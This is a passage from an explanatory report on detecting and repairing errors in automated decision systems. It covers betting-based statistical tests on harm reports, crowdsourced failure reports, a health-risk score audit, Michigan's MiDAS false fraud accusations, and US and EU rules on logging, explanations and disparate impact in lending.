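μ/μ₀ = (ρ_G / ρ) × RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the group's risk of harm divided by the average risk. If ρ_G is at most b times ρ, and μ is at least β times μ₀, then

RR ≥ β / b

In the researchers' example, no group over-reports by more than 25 percent, so b is 1.25. A group over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.75 then has at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk.

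Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 applicants, or 5 percent, and 200 people report. A group of 2,000 applicants, 20 percent of the total, sends 70 of the reports, or 35 percent. Overall there are 0.4 reports for every wrongful refusal, so if the group reports at most 1.25 times as readily as average, it sends at most 0.5 for every wrongful refusal. Its 70 reports then imply at least 140 wrongful refusals, or 7 percent of the group, which is 1.4 times the average rate. In practice nobody would know the total number of wrongful refusals, but the 1.4 figure can be calculated without it, using the group's shares of applicants and reports and a limit on how much more readily the group reports.

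### Testing after every report

Reports arrive over months, and a regulator will want to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But running an ordinary statistical test after each new report would eventually produce a false alarm, because every look at the data is another chance for a coincidence. The test that worked best for Dai and colleagues avoids this by treating each report as a bet. For each group, software starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after every report by

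1 + λ(x − βμ₀)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the group's share of reports is no more than β times its share of the population, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10 percent.

For the group in the example, with β at 1.2, βμ₀ is 0.24. With λ at 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.38 and any other report multiplies it by 0.88. If 35 percent of reports come from the group, the stake will typically reach 10 after about 80 reports. (The actual method adjusts λ as reports come in.)

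Searching many groups produces more false alarms, so Dai and colleagues raise the threshold in proportion to the number of groups (a Bonferroni correction). With 115 groups, the stake has to reach 1,150. The stake grows by multiplication, so reaching that threshold takes about 240 reports in the example, only three times as many as before.

### How many reports the test needed

The researchers first tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the reports in the order they arrived. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Published studies established only later that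 young men were most at risk. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, whereas in early 2021 doctors' case studies would have had to raise that suspicion first.

For mortgages, they had to simulate the reports. They used 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, from a dataset in which the news organisation The Markup had found racial disparities in approvals. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed on average before it flagged its first group, and that group's true relative risk.

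| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

A higher β allows for larger differences in how readily groups report, but it can require more than 20 times as many reports. Even 519 reports could take a long time to collect: if one refused applicant in a hundred reported, the lenders would have to refuse about 52,000 people first. The test also takes longer to find a small minority than a larger group with the same relative risk.

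A faster test needed 60 to 85 reports when β was 1.2. Its guarantee holds only for large samples. When β was 1.6 and most reports came from applicants with poor finances, however, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

The mortgage results show that the method can recover a known disparity, but they don't establish that the refusals were wrong. The public records leave out credit scores, and some applicants with healthy debt ratios may have had poor payment histories.

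### When groups differ in how they report

The reports alone aren't enough to work out b, the highest ratio of reports to harms in any group relative to the average. In the mortgage simulations, b was between 1.4 and 2.7, depending on who reported. If b were 2, a group that sent 1.75 times its share of reports might still have a below-average risk, since 1.75 / 2 is 0.875.

Opacity can create such differences. Suppose a lender takes 1,000 applications through its app and 1,000 through car dealers, and misreads some applicants' pay. The app shows refused applicants the income the lender recorded, while dealers' customers learn only that their income was "insufficient". The lender wrongly refuses 50 app users and 100 dealers' customers. Half of those app users notice and report the error, but only a tenth of those dealers' customers do, so app users send 25 reports and dealers' customers send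 10. App users are half of the applicants but send 71 percent of the reports. If this continued, the test would eventually flag the app users, although the lender wrongly refuses dealers' customers twice as often.

A second formula from Dai and colleagues shows what happens when people can't recognise an error at all. Let t be the rate at which harmed members of a group report and f the rate at which its other members report, both as multiples of the average reporting rate. If I is the share of the group that suffered harm, then

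μ/μ₀ = t × I + f × (1 − I)

For example, if t is 2, f is 1 and a group sends 1.5 times its share of reports, then half of its members suffered harm. Now suppose the population is everyone a lender refused. If these people can't tell a wrongful refusal from a justified one, they report both equally often, so t equals f. The right-hand side then equals f for any I, so the reports contain no information about wrongful refusals.

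Showing every refused applicant the facts in her file would therefore help her own case and make reports more informative. An administrator could also investigate a random sample of reports to see how many are justified in each group, but that would not show how many harmed people did not report. The administrator could estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of the decisions themselves, the method the inspector general used for insurance denials.

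### Written failure reports and Deblinder

The test needs a list of groups and a form that collects the right details, but people's own descriptions can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to list. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) studied users' short written descriptions of how or why a system went wrong, and built a tool called Deblinder to help developers find patterns in them.

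Researchers tested Deblinder on a classifier that detects whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses, with over 99 percent accuracy. Crowd workers looked at photos the classifier had got wrong and wrote 163 reports on why they thought it failed. Deblinder extracts common phrases from the reports and arranges them on a map, with similar ones such as "frames" and "rims" close together. A developer who suspects that clear frames are the problem can find new photos of people wearing them and count the errors. She can also darken the frames in a misclassified photo and see whether the output changes.

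Developers need these checks because the reports describe only failures, and the classifier may be right about nearly everyone with clear frames. The reporters are also guessing at the causes. The classifier may have missed one pair of glasses because the wearer had pushed them down her nose.

Ten AI practitioners tried Deblinder, and many suspected the same weaknesses. Seven identified thin, clear or missing rims as a weakness, and five identified dark or tinted lenses. The researchers then retrained the classifier with 673 extra photos covering the most common suspected weaknesses. At almost every size of training set, these photos improved it more than a similar number of ordinary new photos, although the benefit shrank as the original training set grew.

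The researchers had already picked out the photos the classifier got wrong, whereas users of a deployed system would have to notice mistakes themselves. Cabrera and colleagues therefore think the method works best when people can understand both the input and the output, and expect it to work poorly with financial data. The method might suit content moderation better. If hundreds of users appealed and explained that they had quoted a slogan to criticise it, as the history teacher did, a platform could group their explanations and test its classifier on similar posts.

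### Aggregated individual reporting

In a paper revised in June 2026, Dai and colleagues describe a broader approach called aggregated individual reporting. People report their experiences with one system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain findings lead to action. A hospital might learn from doctors' reports that its note-taking software tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. It could then warn its doctors and tell the developer.

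Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about any AI system, such as one about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. Counting these stories doesn't show how often that software misidentifies someone. Flaw disclosure schemes, such as company programs that pay people to report bugs, cover particular systems but usually deal with each report separately.

The CFPB's complaint database has a similar limitation. The agency forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns across the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which such patterns led to enforcement or legislation. VAERS staff, in contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

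Combined reports have sometimes led to change. FairFare, a project that collected pay data from rideshare drivers, helped them organise and influenced legislation. In another project, volunteers used a browser extension from the nonprofit Mozilla to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

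If an AI system's operator also runs the reporting system, it can fix the errors it finds, but it can also keep embarrassing findings secret. An outside group can publish the findings but may run out of money. Either may also receive false or mass-produced reports, as the CFPB's experience with credit repair firms suggests. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so its value there remains largely untested.

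### Audits with access to records

Reporting systems cannot reveal harms that nobody notices. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found such a harm and described it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). US hospitals were using a commercial risk score to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Patients did not apply for the programme, so those who were not chosen never received a refusal that they could question.

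The researchers obtained records for nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital, including their scores, illnesses, medical costs and race. They compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the score at which patients were automatically identified for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The score did not use race as an input.

They traced the gap to the developer's choice to train the model to predict the cost of a patient's care. Costs were easy to measure and seemed a reasonable substitute for medical need. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. Since the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, a developer who checked only its cost predictions would have found no racial bias. An accurate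 explanation of one patient's low score might have cited low past spending, and a doctor could easily have found that reasonable.

Eliminating the gap would have raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 percent.

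The audit was possible because the hospital recorded illnesses for all its patients, whether or not they joined the programme. A lender has repayment records only for the people it lent to. It also often has no record of applicants' race, because US law generally forbids lenders to ask about it outside mortgage lending. Lenders then have to estimate race from names and addresses.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

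For almost 50 years, American lenders had a legal reason to attempt such audits anyway. Regulation B recognised disparate-impact liability, so a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral policy disproportionately harmed people of one race or sex, for example, and the lender could not justify it. A minimum income requirement might exclude more women than men, but the lender could defend it by showing that income predicted repayment.

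The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, removed this form of liability from the regulation. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The CFPB's main argument is based on the wording of ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under civil rights laws whose text refers to the consequences of actions as well as people's motives. The CFPB finds no such language in ECOA. Opponents say the text does support these claims and cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts may look at "the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB replies that a committee report cannot make up for words missing from the statute. The Supreme Court has never decided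 whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

The two sides also disagree about how liability affects lenders' behaviour. The CFPB worries that lenders will consider race when they design their policies, which ECOA exists to prevent, to avoid being sued over the results. It also fears that they will avoid new methods whose effects on each group are hard to predict. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many critics argued that disparate-impact liability matters more as lenders adopt complex AI models. In *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), the National Association of Consumer Advocates argued that many lenders routinely analyse disparities, and gave examples of lenders that had adopted fairer practices as a result.

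Comparing groups of applicants is one of the few ways a lender can get a hint that it has turned good borrowers away. One industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anyone creditworthy, but that incentive works only if a lender can tell who is creditworthy.

### Lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the plaintiffs include firms that help lenders detect and reduce bias in credit models. These firms know how lenders use such tests, but they stand to lose business if lenders stop testing.

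The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, according to a later post by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Both sides must finish submitting written arguments by 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that whoever loses will appeal. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed a second suit in that state on 29 October, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

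### Lenders' remaining reasons to look for disparities

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, and its decision remains binding even though the federal housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation. But the Act generally doesn't cover credit cards or car loans.

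For those products, enforcement depends largely on the state. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Massachusetts attorney general had already reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with the student lender Earnest, whose AI model had considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

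Where only ECOA applies, a lender may now see more risk in looking for a disparity than in not looking. If it finds one and does nothing, a plaintiff could cite that as evidence of intent to discriminate. If it adjusts its model to help the disadvantaged group, someone else could accuse it of discriminating intentionally. Some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance.

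If lenders do less of this testing, they may also miss faults that have nothing to do with race. Suppose Hispanic applicants to the lender that misreads weekly pay are more likely than others to be paid weekly. A comparison of refusal rates would show a gap between Hispanic and other applicants with similar jobs. An engineer investigating the gap could find the misread payroll feed, which causes wrongful refusals of weekly-paid applicants of every background.

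## From a found error to a corrected system

Suppose the applicant on weekly pay appeals with a payslip and wins. A clerk corrects her recorded income from $1,000 to $4,333 a month but cannot change the software that misreads the payroll feed, and the engineers may never hear about the case.

Stewart observes that algorithms make identical decisions across thousands of cases. A successful appeal against a software decision can therefore reveal more than an appeal against a loan officer's judgement, because everyone with the same inputs got the same result. But the lender can find those people only if it kept the right records.

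### The records a repair needs

| Record | In the weekly-pay case | Use in the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | Income of $1,000 a month, from the payroll feed | Compare them with the true facts |
| Model version | The model in use that day | Run the decision again |
| Threshold and rules | Income of at least $2,500 a month | See which condition she failed |
| Reasons issued | "Insufficient income" | Check the notice against the calculation |
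| Reviewer's action | A loan officer confirmed the refusal | Separate software faults from human ones |
| Appeal result and grounds | Reversed, because a payslip showed weekly pay | Find other appeals with the same grounds |

The input values are easily lost because many databases keep only the current value. Once the clerk has replaced $1,000 with $4,333, an engineer who opens the file sees a refusal that the new figure doesn't explain. The lender needs to keep a separate copy of the inputs used for each decision. It also needs to record the reason for each reversal in a form that software can count. If ten reversals in a month were marked "pay period misread", the engineers would know to check the feed.

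### Repairing the weekly-pay fault

The engineer first tries to reproduce the refusal by running the stored inputs through the same model version and rules. If the software now approves the loan, something outside the record, such as a loan officer's override, must have caused the refusal.

If the software refuses the loan again, she changes one thing at a time. When she corrects only the income, the software approves the loan, so the fault is in the data. If it had still refused, she would have checked the model, the threshold and how staff used the output. She then traces the income figure to its source and finds that the payroll company sent "1,000" with a code for weekly pay, and that the lender's import program ignored the code.

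The fix is to multiply weekly pay by 52 and divide by 12. Until it is ready, the lender can have a person check every refusal that relies on this feed.

To test the fix, the engineer runs last year's applications through the old and new versions and reads a sample of the decisions that changed. She might find that one payroll company uses the weekly code for pay it has already converted to a monthly figure. The new version would then turn an income of $3,000 a month into $13,000, and the lender would make loans that people couldn't repay. Those borrowers would have no reason to appeal, so the lender might not notice until they defaulted. If the lender also trained its model on the misread incomes, the engineers need to correct the training data, retrain the model and repeat the comparison.

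In Dai and colleagues' example of a faulty ChatGPT update, the operator also investigates why its evaluations missed the problem. After a similar investigation, the lender might start checking the average recorded income for each payroll company every month.

The next task is to find past cases. If w is an applicant's weekly pay, the lender recorded her monthly income as w when it was really 52w/12. She wrongly failed the income requirement if

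w < 2,500 ≤ 52w/12

which covers everyone who earned between about $577 and $2,500 a week. Suppose the lender refused 1,900 such people in the 18 months since it connected the feed. With corrected incomes, the software approves 1,200 of them, and the other 700 still fail for other reasons, such as a recent default. The lender should also check people it approved for smaller loans or at higher rates because of the misread income. They never received a refusal and are even less likely to have complained.

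When the fault is in a model, the affected cases are harder to find. If a platform's classifier misclassifies posts that quote slogans to criticise them, no database field marks those posts. The platform would have to run the corrected classifier on everything it had removed, assuming it kept the posts, and have people read a sample of the results.

Finally, the lender has to tell the 1,200 people and compensate them. A belated approval does little for someone who has already borrowed elsewhere. If she took out a three-year loan of $10,000 at 18 percent when this lender would have charged 11 percent, she pays about $34 more a month, or $1,230 in total. Other losses, such as a job she couldn't take because she had no car, don't appear in the lender's records. The lender could pay everyone a standard sum and let people claim more if they can show a larger loss. If it paid only those who asked,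 it would miss most of the people who never suspected an error.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had to re-examine tens of thousands of decisions after its unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) dates the false accusations from October 2013 to August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020), an article in a union newspaper, puts the number of people falsely accused at up to 40,000.

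The plaintiffs in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* alleged a fault in MiDAS that resembled the weekly-pay error. They said the software spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over every week of the quarter. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, this method would assign her $500 for each of the 13 weeks, including those in which she earned nothing. The software could then treat her truthful report of no earnings as false.

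Three sources give different figures for how often the fraud findings were wrong. According to Open Minds, a state audit in February 2016 found that only 8 percent of appeals upheld the fraud finding. Open Minds calls this a 92 percent error rate, but it covers only people who appealed. A state review made public in December 2016 found that 93 percent of the computer system's determinations were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 more cases dating from 2013 to 2015. By May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The 93 percent figure covers only decisions the computer made, which probably explains much of the gap between it and the 47.5 percent.

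The first two figures are almost the same, but they could have been far apart, as they were for Medicare Advantage denials. To learn how often the computer was wrong, Michigan had to re-examine findings that nobody had appealed.

The agency's notices help explain why this took so long. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency needed to do more to tell people why it was accusing them. Open Minds reports that inadequate notices in 2014 had kept people from appealing in time. *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a union newsletter from the Michigan AFL-CIO, adds that the computer made accusations without human oversight and sent messages to obscure online accounts, often at least six months later. Someone who had found a new job by then had little reason to log in. A letter saying that she had reported no earnings for a particular week, while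 the agency's records showed $500, would have let her check the accusation against her payslips.

People who appealed had to wait. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, although it had begun to grow before MiDAS started. A lawyer described people taking time off work and bringing documents to a hearing, then having the case dismissed when they arrived. A dismissal cleared one person without establishing why the accusation had been wrong. In autumn 2015, the agency said that employees would start checking the system's findings.

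The re-reviews led to about $21 million in refunds. People who wanted compensation for other losses had to sue. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, nine years after the earliest false accusations.

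The re-reviews also didn't fix all the faults in the software. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that a later audit found the agency had not programmed its fraud software correctly. This time the agency had set penalties too low in at least 49.4 percent of cases and may have missed $840 million. People who are charged too little don't appeal, so appeals could not have revealed this fault.

### The EU AI Act

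The EU's AI Act has rules for several stages of correction, but some of the most important do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits. It does not include moderating posts. The table gives the dates for Annex III systems.

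| Provision | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Operators must monitor the system and keep its logs | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 72 | Developers must monitor how their systems perform after release | 2 August 2026, but effect unclear until December 2027 |
| Article 85 | Anyone can complain to an authority about a breach of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
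| Article 86 | People can ask the operator to explain a decision | 2 August 2026, but effect unclear until December 2027 |

The uncertainty arises because Articles 72 and 86 apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Someone who asks for an explanation today may be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

The logs required by the EU AI Act may lack the information needed for a repair. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. A lender could argue that a log showing when the model ran is enough, even if it omits the applicant's recorded income.

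The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an operator that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights to suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. The operator must also keep logs for at least six months, but errors can take much longer to surface. Michigan, for example, published its first re-review results more than three years after MiDAS made its earliest false accusations. Banks instead follow the record-keeping rules in financial law, which may require them to keep logs for longer.

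Article 72 originally required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans. After the amendments, the Commission only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Developers can design monitoring that suits their product, but authorities will find it harder to compare results across developers.

An authority must consider a complaint under *Article 85* when it supervises the market, but the article doesn't require it to rule on whether the complainant should have got her loan. She also has to allege a breach of the Act, which is harder than showing that her income was recorded incorrectly. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the EU's AI Office handles complaints about some systems, including those built into the largest platforms, and national authorities handle the rest. Complaints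 could still help an authority notice a pattern if enough people report the same fault.

Article 86 may be more useful to an individual. The European Commission's *Article 86* describes a right to clear and meaningful explanations of decisions that significantly affect people. It covers decisions based on a system's output, so it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Whether they do will depend partly on whether operators must give recorded values or only name factors. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme, warns that operators may avoid the duty by arguing that their system falls under an exception to the high-risk category.

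The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model without meeting the new duties, which gives it a reason to put off major repairs. Correcting a payroll feed would probably not count as a significant design change, but replacing a faulty model might.

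The amendments add a new Article 4a, which makes it easier for operators to look for bias but doesn't require them to. It lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough.

### Colorado's new law

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as lending, jobs and housing. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

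Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the operator must describe the system's role and explain how the person can get more information, including the system's version number and the sources of her data. She can then ask for her personal data and have factual errors in it corrected. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores.

The applicant on weekly pay can also request a human review. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider primary evidence rather than default to the system's output. In her case, someone with the power to approve the loan would look at her payslip. But the operator only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a lender could argue that reviewing refusals of very small loans costs too much.

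The law does not require the lender to look for other applicants affected by the same fault. The 2024 act required yearly reviews of systems for discrimination, but the new law drops this requirement. Operators must keep records for at least three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the law. The law gives version identifiers and logs of changes as examples, which would help an engineer rerun a decision only if the lender had also kept the inputs.

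Of the three domains covered here, the law will mostly affect lending. It excludes content moderation and largely exempts health insurers, and insurers that already follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying. It also excludes fraud-prevention technology, so an agency with a system like MiDAS might argue that the law does not apply.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. If a violation can be fixed, the operator normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue, but it may not get that time if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For fiscal year 2026–27, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, enforcement will probably depend on a few prominent cases.

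### Who pays for an error

A lender has a financial reason to fix the payroll feed but much less reason to compensate the people it has already refused. In the example, the fault led the lender to refuse 1,200 good applicants in 18 months, or 800 a year. If the lender earns $300 on an average loan, fixing the feed is worth $240,000 a year. If all 1,200 borrowed elsewhere on the terms described above, compensating them would cost about $1.5 million, or more than six years of that gain. Identifying them would also create a list that their lawyers could use. A lender that considers only its own finances would therefore fix the feed without telling the applicants about the error.

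Michigan collected money from the people it accused of fraud. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the fund that received penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Rising revenue from fraud penalties can look like better fraud detection, and an agency under pressure to find fraud has little reason to question it. The growth doesn't show that anyone tolerated false accusations for the money, and some of the penalties were presumably justified.

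Stewart argues that operators benefit when outsiders can test their systems, because the tests reveal defects they would otherwise miss and reduce their legal risk. This is plausible for the lender, which loses profitable customers without knowing it. It is less plausible for an insurer that saves money by wrongly denying a claim, unless appeals, penalties or lost customers cost it more than it saves.

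Duties to keep records and monitor systems also cost money. The EU justified its postponement partly by saying that technical standards were late and that complying without them would be much more expensive. Storing copies of people's incomes or medical details for years increases the harm from a data breach. These are good reasons to limit who can see the records and to delete them after a fixed period. But if operators delete them before most errors come to light, they can't find the people those errors affected.

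There is little evidence yet on whether such duties lead to more corrections. Colorado's law and the EU's logging rules have not taken effect. Stewart's legal cases don't show how often errors were corrected, because a settlement of at least $50,000 counted as a success whether or not the operator changed its software. The cases do suggest that disputes over evidence cause delay, since 17 of the 28 cases where challengers had no access to evidence were still unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 where they had some.

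Michigan made corrections after outside pressure from auditors, lawyers, journalists and politicians. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, argued in 2016 that the state should re-examine every fraud finding itself, without people having to push it for due process. The state could do this because it still had the files.
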